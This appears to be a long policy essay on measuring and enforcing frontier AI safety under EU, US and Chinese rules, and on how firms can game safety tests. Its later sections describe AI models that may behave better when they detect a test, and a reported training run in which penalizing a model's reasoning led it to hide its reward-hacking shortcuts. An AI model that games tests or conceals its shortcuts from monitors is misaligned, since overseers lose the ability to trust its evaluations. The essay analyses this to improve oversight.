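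Article 56 provides for codes of practice to explain how developers can meet these duties. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act. The Commission must instead assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. Under the regulation's preamble, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts some commentators who have described the Code of Practice as creating one, including Martino Lena in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026).

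A developer could therefore follow every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways.

### What the Code asks developers to measure

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies a process in some detail but lets the developer set the numbers.

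1. The developer writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It has to justify the criteria and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.
2. During development, it runs quick evaluations at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute.
3. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, which includes describing how each harm could happen, testing the model and estimating the risk.
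4. It compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

In many cases, the Code calls for developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods. They may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, but that is hard to do because a test that doesn't find a risk usually proves little. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

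AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting measurable tiers in advance limits a developer's discretion when it is about to release a model. But two developers can still choose very different thresholds and each give a plausible justification.

The evaluation standards leave similar room for interpretation. METR (2025) published a sample framework based on the Code, which calls for internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions tested), external validity (it also holds under other conditions) and reproducibility. It also calls for "appropriate safety margins", which serve the same purpose as a factory's guard band. A margin of either two or 20 percentage points could be called appropriate.

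Article 56 allows codes to contain key performance indicators, which are measurable targets. But the chairs left them out of the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

Common risk tiers would be another way to add numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a shared standard for them. Its report favors quantitative tiers, which show how much harm to expect from a given capability, and recommends systematic qualitative analysis where numbers aren't possible. The report describes this as a foundation and says a complete standard needs more work.

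### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office's evaluations can include access to source code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

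The Office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The July regulation gives the Office stronger powers, such as entering companies' premises and sealing records, over many AI systems that companies build on their own models, but not over the models themselves.

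Besides testing a model, the Office has to decide what the result means. Suppose one developer requires extra safeguards when a model scores 40% on a hacking test, and another requires them only at 70%. A model that scores 55% would trigger safeguards at the first company but not at the second. The Office has no official threshold to settle which company is right. It can still argue that the second company has failed to reduce a systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the company to do so whatever its own framework contains. A court would then have to judge the threshold with the help of experts, probably after the model had been on sale for some time.

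### American frameworks and British best practice

California's attorney general would have a harder time making that argument, because SB 53 mainly holds a large developer to the framework it has published. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a good testing standard existed, developers would have to address it in their frameworks but wouldn't have to adopt its pass mark.

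Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test, and its new model scores 65%. Releasing the model without the extra safeguards would break the law. But the developer could first raise the threshold to 70%, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and then probably release it lawfully. Developers also have a reason to make vague promises, because those are harder to break. Much the same is true in New York and Illinois.

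The case for this approach is that developers have most of the expertise and governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. This is a good argument for a first law, but it is weaker if the disclosed results can't be compared. A legislature can't learn much about the right threshold from three developers that used different tests, set-ups and scoring rules.

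According to the Carnegie report, the federal government was still trying to answer similar questions in November 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Such tests can inform a standard, but a developer that only takes part voluntarily doesn't need to pass them to release its model.

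In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a plan to develop technical best practice that could later inform standards. This order seems sensible because testers can find out which methods work on real models before they become compulsory. The institute also has practical experience that most standards committees lack. But it can't compel developers to cooperate, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

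### China's numerical pass rates

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets sample sizes and pass rates.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
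| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The document has practical force even though it is not a statute. Providers of many public AI services must register them with the authorities, and the document tells providers to submit an assessment against its requirements when they register. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory.

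The sample sizes are reasonable for the pass marks. A model that gives unacceptable answers 12% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting at least 90% of 1,000 questions right. The last two rows also work well as a pair, since a model can't pass by refusing everything.

The rates mostly measure whether a service follows China's content rules. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violation of privacy. It wasn't designed to measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its operators' control. A 95% refusal rate would also be far too low for weapons questions. If a model answers one dangerous request in 20, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer.

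An average can also hide complete failure on individual risks. If a provider spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three of them and still score just over 90%.

The provider also assembles its own bank of questions and may carry out the assessment itself. Since 90% is easier to reach when the questions are easy, the provider keeps some control over the test's difficulty even when the pass rates are fixed. A regulator that wants the number to mean the same thing for every company has to control the questions as well.

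### Should developers define their own test?

Some of a developer's most important decisions look like technical details, such as how to score refusals. Suppose a model answers 30% of the questions in a dangerous-capability test correctly, gets 30% wrong and refuses the other 40%. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the testers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious choice, since it assumes that the model could have answered correctly. But another developer could count refusals as failures, report 30% instead of 70% for the model in this example, and describe its method just as openly.

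As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Developers would explain each decision under the same headings, so that the Office could compare the decisions and question the outliers. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards too ambitious while the technology changes so fast. The list would cost little and could start soon, but on its own it would not require developers to change a bad decision once they had explained it.

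Developers know their own models best, and a regulator that ignored their advice would write worse tests. But that expertise doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk the public should accept. A law can separate the decision about how to measure risk from the decision about how much to allow. The table shows one way to do so for a rule on agents that falsify their records.

| Decision | Example | Who could make it |
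|---|---|---|
| The behavior to limit | An agent must report its actions truthfully | Legislature |
| The pass mark and the proof required | At most 1% of runs, with 95% confidence | Regulator, by public rule |
| The protocol | Types of task, tools, number of runs, grading and treatment of refusals | Public testing institute, in numbered versions |
| The live tasks | 3,000 runs on unpublished tasks | Independent testers |
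| How to build a model that passes | Training, monitoring or both | Developer |

The institute could then replace a worn-out set of tasks in weeks without changing the pass mark. It would have to run the old and new sets on the same models, because harder tasks would tighten the standard even if the pass mark stayed at 1%. If the results differed greatly, the regulator should have to approve the new set.

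### Standards committees and secret tests

Giving the protocol to a standards committee raises different problems. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and voters can't remove their members. Large companies can afford to send staff to meetings for years, while universities and charities often can't. The AI Act asks for balanced representation of interests and effective participation by all relevant stakeholders, but it doesn't guarantee that a committee will include people who understand biological weapons or deceptive models. Some of the people who know most about these subjects work for security agencies and can't discuss what they know.

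These are good reasons to limit what a committee decides. A committee can settle technical questions well, such as whether testers should reset an agent's computer between runs, but whether one catastrophe in 10,000 years is acceptable is a political question. The Commission also has some control, because a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal.

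Courts have made European standards more open to challenge. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several harmonised standards that people would otherwise have to buy. A developer or a citizen can now read the rule and argue about what it means, though neither ruling makes judges good at reviewing sample sizes.

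A secret test is harder to contest than a public one. Publishing the questions would let developers train on them, but a company that loses the right to sell a model will reasonably want to see what the model got wrong. The regulator could publish the protocol and its known error rates, and show the failed items to the company's experts, who would be legally bound to keep them confidential. A second laboratory could test the model on new tasks written by the same procedure, and the regulator should combine the two sets of results, as with any retest. Outsiders would still have to trust the testers to some extent, especially where the questions are dangerous.

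### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Outside auditors can check a developer's measurements, but the market is small, so they may depend on the developer for income. The chairs of the EU Code's safety working groups, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. If ten developers shared four auditors, each auditor would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it around 40% of its income, so even an honest auditor might give a client the benefit of the doubt.

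Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still fund the audits, but none could punish an auditor by switching to another.

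Strict cooling-off periods would protect auditors' independence, but so few people have the necessary skills that there might not be enough left to do the audits. The credits of the Carnegie report on SB 53 illustrate how much these people change jobs. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

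Brundage and colleagues also want a public-interest body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They define four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

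Independent auditors also need a standard to audit against. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors with no financial ties to a developer will still mainly check whether the company has kept promises it wrote itself. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. That would make audits more demanding, but without a public pass mark, two good auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

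## Preventing firms from meeting the measure without becoming safer

A public pass mark makes models easier to compare, but it also gives every developer a reason to reach the mark as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way may not make the model safer. Four kinds of failure let a firm reach the mark without making its model safer.

| Failure | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Gives the tester a false result | Submits a safer model than the one it sells |
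| Tuning to the test | Improves the model only under test conditions | Trains it on questions that closely resemble the test |
| Neglect of what is not measured | Moves effort away from dangers outside the test | Cuts work on agent security to reduce harmful answers |
| Selection of lucky results | Tests many versions and reports the best score | Publishes one result out of ten |

Of the ways a firm can meet the measure without becoming safer, only fraud requires dishonesty. The others can happen when honest engineers are trying to comply, so a regulator who looks only for cheating will miss them.

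### How effort follows the measurement

Goodhart's law, in its popular version, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the economist Charles Goodhart's own version, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something (both are quoted in Singh, Nan et al., 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). For example, models that refuse more of the dangerous questions on a test may well be safer, as long as nobody has trained them for that test. Once companies need those refusals to sell a model, developers will train for refusals on the test, and the link to safety will weaken.

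In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of how people can meet a measure while neglecting what it leaves out. An employee divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The employee prefers some work to none and cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided. On a fixed wage, the employee is therefore willing to do both tasks if asked. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, however small, the employee can earn more for the same total effort by dropping the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to offer no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of teachers, who might neglect to teach creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores.

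A developer would rarely stop working on unmeasured dangers completely, because it has other reasons to reduce them, such as its reputation. But moving even some of its effort to the measured dangers can increase the total risk. Suppose a developer has 20 safety engineers working on two dangers, and the yearly risk from each danger is 100 in a million divided by the number of engineers working on it. With ten engineers on each, the total risk is 20 in a million. If the law requires only one danger to be measured and the developer moves six engineers to it, the measured risk falls from 10 to 6.25 in a million, but the other rises from 10 to 25, so the total rises to 31.25.

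Unlike a bonus, a pass mark doesn't reward a developer for exceeding it. A developer that comfortably meets a standard will therefore divert little effort to it from other work, but one that falls just short could assign all its engineers to meeting it.

Regulators can easily leave something out of a safety standard. American regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines and hazardous household products. Companies complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open. The Regulatory Review reports that many left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. The standard did not require containers that adults could open until years later. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

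Both standards went wrong without anyone needing to cheat. Regulators corrected each by adding a second requirement, but only after people had been exposed to the danger. For catastrophic AI risks, a regulator would have to find such flaws in advance, perhaps by asking a developer's engineers what they would stop doing if only the official score mattered.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a new model in the United States. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department, a manufacturer applying for one had to submit results from a standard emissions test. It also had to describe and justify every device that adjusted the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The test takes place on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, and follows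 a published pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern lets laboratories compare results, but it also makes the test easy to recognize.

Volkswagen's software recognized an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a treadmill. The software switched on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. *VW diesel crisis timeline of events* reports an allegation that one manager ordered the use of cheating software after realizing that his team couldn't meet the limit within design constraints set by other departments.

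The discovery began with a small research contract, which West Virginia University (2019) puts at about $69,000. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to know how much European-designed diesel cars polluted on American roads. The university's researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. California's vehicle laboratory ran the standard test on two of the cars, and *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compares those results with the road measurements. The limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer.

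| Car | Standard laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route |

The cars had no fault codes, and both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. But Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three or four times those in the laboratory would not be surprising, and that the United States had no road standard for such cars. Cheating that produced only a gap of that size might therefore have escaped suspicion.

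The report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. By then it had been selling cars with the software for about seven years. The final total was about 590,000 cars.

In 1998, before the Volkswagen case, the EPA sued the leading makers of diesel truck engines over almost the same trick. Their engines met the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test but polluted more on long drives. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. They argue that a performance rule can only be as effective as its test, and that the EPA could have anticipated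 Volkswagen's method.

Before the scandal became public, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add real-driving tests to the approval of new cars (ICCT 2014). Since September 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which gave manufacturers time to adapt and allowed for errors in the portable instruments. The problem extended beyond one company. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* identifies suspicious emissions among diesel cars approved before road testing began and explains that some manufacturers had described emission strategies that count as illegal under later rulings by the EU's highest court.

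Training could accidentally produce a similar switch in an AI model, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. In the Volkswagen case, investigators could look for the code and the people who approved it, but no engineer would have written the AI model's switch, and the company might not know it exists.

### Tuned models and lucky scores

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides evidence of both tuning and selection. Its users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model by how often it wins and against which models. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models.

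"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the effect of tuning by comparing versions of one model trained with the same budget but different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When the Arena's share of the data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, so someone who saw only the ArenaHard result would have greatly overestimated the model's overall improvement.

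Without such an experiment, tuning is hard to prove. Schoon (2026) reports in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that when Google launched Gemini 4, some people claimed it struggled in real use despite impressive test scores, and Google defended its performance. A disappointing model may have been tuned to its tests, or its critics may have given it tasks that the tests were not designed to cover.

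A developer can raise its score without tuning anything, by testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it trains ten equally good variants, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only that one adds about 3 points.

| Variants tested | Average gain in standard deviations | Gain if scores vary by 2 points |
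|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

If the variants differ in true ability, some of the gain is real. Suppose their abilities vary by 1 point, in addition to the 2 points of chance variation. The highest-scoring of ten variants will then score about 3.4 points above average, but only 0.7 points will reflect greater ability. A second test on fresh questions would remove the rest, because luck on the first test doesn't carry over.

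Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. The researchers couldn't see those scores, so they submitted two identical copies of their own model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 20 points too high by luck alone.

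The paper's simulations are less clear, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and another gives about 50 points from 20. The paper also acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Neither point affects the main finding, since the two copies were identical and anyone could repeat the experiment. The researchers want the Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The limit alone would not be enough, since the table shows that the best of three still gains 0.85 standard deviations.

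### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can sometimes raise a safety score just by training a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ability tests, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. They did on around half of the benchmarks.

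In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer result. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on the safety benchmark as on the capability score, and −1 means that they rank in the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
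| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

If a law set a pass mark on the first two benchmarks, a developer could probably meet it by training a larger model, which would also tend to know more about biological weapons. A more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions, so a benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate. But the developer can't cite the higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded or that overall risk has fallen. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

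Later research supports the warning. Given the MASK results described earlier, a test that confuses accuracy with honesty would make larger models look more honest than they are. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label disagree, which suggests that a low correlation with capability is not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety. It might measure something else, or mostly noise.

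### Penalizing the evidence instead of the behavior

During training, models sometimes take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Developers can often catch these because the model mentions them in its written reasoning. In October 2026, Google described a more worrying case, in which a training run accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning itself (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

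*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%, which an inspector counting those words would have reported as a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts it originally took.

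This was a small run that Google didn't use for any product, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. But it's fairly clear that penalizing the reasoning caused the effect, because in a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

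A legal target could create the same pressure. Suppose a law allowed signs of deception in no more than 0.1% of a model's reasoning transcripts. A developer whose model was at 0.5% could look for the cause of the deception, which might take months, or train the model until the signs disappeared. The second method would be faster and meet the limit, but it could leave the deception in place and make it harder to detect. A developer that never trained on the reasoning could still cause this problem to some extent by repeatedly choosing the version whose transcripts showed the fewest signs of deception.

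A safer rule would apply the limit to actions that testers can check against independent logs, and would use the model's reasoning only as a source of clues. It could also require developers to disclose any training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning. However, developers would lose a quick way to remove disturbing text, and a model whose reasoning openly described its shortcuts could look worse to the public than one whose reasoning left them out.

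### Remedies and their costs

Secret tests make tuning harder, but a test may stop being secret the first time it is used. Singh and colleagues note that companies running Arena models on their own servers can collect every prompt those models receive, and they could collect a regulator's questions the same way. The regulator could run the model on its own computers, but thieves would then have another place to steal it from. It could also retire questions after one use. The Virology Capabilities Test reportedly cost $0.4 million, so a new set of questions at that price for each of 30 releases a year would cost $12 million. Secret questions also don't help if the model can still detect that it is being tested, just as changing the pattern of speeds in an emissions test might not have worked against software that detected the treadmill.

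Unannounced audits can check whether the model on sale is the one that passed. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that models tested on the Arena were the same as those on sale. Inspectors could open ordinary customer accounts and repeat part of the official test without telling the developer. Developers would have to register each version, because they update their models often and could otherwise explain any difference as a recent change. To test models that a company uses only internally, inspectors would need a legal right to enter at short notice and run tests, which would disrupt the company's work and increase the risk of leaks.

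Using several measures at once reduces neglect, as the second requirement for medicine containers did. The developer should have to pass each one separately, since an average can hide a failure. But more tests mean more false fails and higher costs. To save money, a regulator could choose three out of ten measures at random for each audit and announce them only when the audit begins. A developer that neglected one of the ten would have a 30% chance of facing that measure in any one audit, and an 88% chance of facing it at least once in six audits. This works only for dangers that someone knows how to measure.

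Checking cars in real use would have exposed Volkswagen much earlier, and the study that eventually did so cost very little compared with the damage. Regulators can also use roadside sensors to measure exhaust from passing cars, which requires nothing of the driver and prevents the manufacturer from choosing the car. *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (TRUE Initiative, 2018) used this method. For AI agents, a regulator could compare a random sample of agents' reports from real use with logs of what the agents did. It would need a separate limit for real use, as Europe has for cars, because real tasks differ from test tasks. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since the sample would include people's work and conversations. Sampling would also reveal little about catastrophic misuse, which is too rare to appear in most samples.

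Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but doesn't report. At Volkswagen, some employees knew about the software long before the researchers did. Automotive Fleet quotes the Justice Department as saying that people disagreed about the project at a meeting while the software was still in development. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection should also cover contractors and outside testers, who may see the evidence first. Some reports will be mistaken, and some could expose trade secrets or dangerous information, so the government needs an office with the expertise and security to handle them. Whistleblowers can't help if a model has learned to deceive its testers and no employee has noticed.

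Penalties for deceiving the tester have to be large because discovery is uncertain. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model early and thinks it has a 5% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. At the same odds, a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53 for a single violation, would deter cheating only when the gain is below $50,000. Audits that double the chance of discovery halve the fine needed.

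Volkswagen's penalties came to $4.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That is roughly $7,300 per car. The truck-engine makers had paid only $83 million in 1998, in what was then the EPA's largest enforcement settlement, and that evidently didn't deter Volkswagen. The company also pleaded guilty to obstruction for destroying documents. It had to accept an independent monitor for three years and could not hire the monitor's firm for at least two years afterward.

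Very large fines can also discourage honest companies from looking for problems or writing down what they find. American law partly avoids this by defining a prohibited "defeat device" by its effect. With some exceptions, such as protecting the engine, a device counts if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. An AI law could likewise prohibit developers from knowingly selling a model whose safeguards work substantially better in tests than in ordinary use, whoever or whatever caused the difference. As with incident reports, the largest fines would be for concealment, and a developer that promptly reported the problem would only have to fix the model and retake the test.

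## Deciding when to regulate process instead of results

If legislators can't find a measure that tracks the harm and is hard to game, they can still regulate how firms manage the risk. The firm-written frameworks in current American law already work this way. Supporters think this approach suits general-purpose AI better than performance standards do, while critics expect it to produce paperwork instead of safety. Other industries provide some evidence for both views.

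### The case for management-based regulation

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that the "guardrails" policymakers often call for in AI only work beside a road whose course is known. People use the same general-purpose model for coding, research and drafting, and its developer keeps changing it. A uniform performance test suits products that are fairly alike and fail in ways the regulator understands. The harmful outputs of general-purpose models may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

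Rules that prescribe a technique have similar problems. A ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by zip code, and it could prevent the developer from checking whether the model does so.

Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to keep its AI on a "leash". The firm would list the system's uses and the ways it could fail, test for those failures, fix what it finds, keep records and repeat these steps. Outside auditors would check the work. The duties would be lighter for a tool that recommends movies than for one that could seriously hurt someone.

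They accept ordinary performance tests for narrow uses. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, can take the same test as any other braking system, because the test measures how the car stops, not how the software works. They also accept specific rules for well-understood problems within a general-purpose model. They therefore disagree with supporters of performance standards mostly about how many AI risks are narrow enough to test.

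Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a more general way to choose. If a regulator can measure the result cheaply, a performance standard can work. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe one technique for all of them. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so they may be more alike than the food plants and chemical factories in the 2003 paper, but their technology is changing quickly.

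### A safety management system for AI

In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, published in Fortune in May 2026, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) makes a related proposal for an "AI Safety Management System" based on continuous, independent evaluation of AI in real use. Testers working before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has invented yet. Stoica would keep pre-release tests as a baseline. Firms would have heavier duties if their systems were more autonomous or had more impact, and some legal protection if they monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly.

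Future tools are a good reason to keep testing models after release. A model that is harmless in a chat window at release may cause harm when a customer later connects it to laboratory robots. Stoica has a commercial interest in evaluation as co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

The proposal is weaker on catastrophes because it would target only "demonstrable harms". That may be enough for fraud, where investigators can learn from early cases, but the first demonstrable harm from a biological weapon could be the catastrophe itself. The comparison with people is also inconclusive, because governments restrict who can buy explosives even though they don't imprison everyone who could build a bomb.

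Stoica's system, despite its name, would also rely heavily on measuring results. Stoica wants "clear, outcome-based rules", and continuous evaluation would have to supply the evidence that a firm had broken one.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that process rules can avoid the most important political decision, which is how much risk to accept. It criticizes the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, for requiring risk management without making that decision. It proposes deciding the acceptable level of risk separately from the methods for meeting it.

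1. The government sets a result, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the result.
3. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and enforces them. It might, for example, analyze data from a company's cars to find driving patterns that make accidents more likely.
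5. The government checks the results and can suspend the license of a regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, since all would have to achieve the same result. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract investment in better ways to monitor AI. Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI and Clark listed one with Anthropic, and such regulators might oversee both companies.

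The government could set its goal as a broad principle instead of a number, but it would still need to know which regulators were achieving it. Suppose two private regulators each oversee five frontier models for two years. One is careful, and each of its models has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The other is lax, and the chance is 1 in 100. The careful regulator has a 99.9% chance of getting through the two years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has a 90% chance, so the government would usually see no difference between their records. If the lax regulator also charged less, it would probably win most of the business.

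Hadfield and Clark don't think their model suits every setting. A field with only two or three companies might not support several competing regulators, and private regulators might help their clients cheat. They warn of the harm that can follow when governments fail to supervise the private firms they rely on, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak official oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

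### Did process rules reduce harm in other industries?

The evidence on pollution is fairly encouraging. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants covered by these rules with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The covered plants cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change production so that it created less pollution.

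The comparison matters because pollution was also falling in states without planning laws. Massachusetts, which had one, reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states had better-than-average declines without a comparable program. The Massachusetts law didn't require firms to carry out their plans, so any benefit had to come from what managers learned and chose to do.

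Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programs cut the average factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. These programs included technical advice, grants and reporting penalties, so the result is only indirect evidence for compulsory planning.

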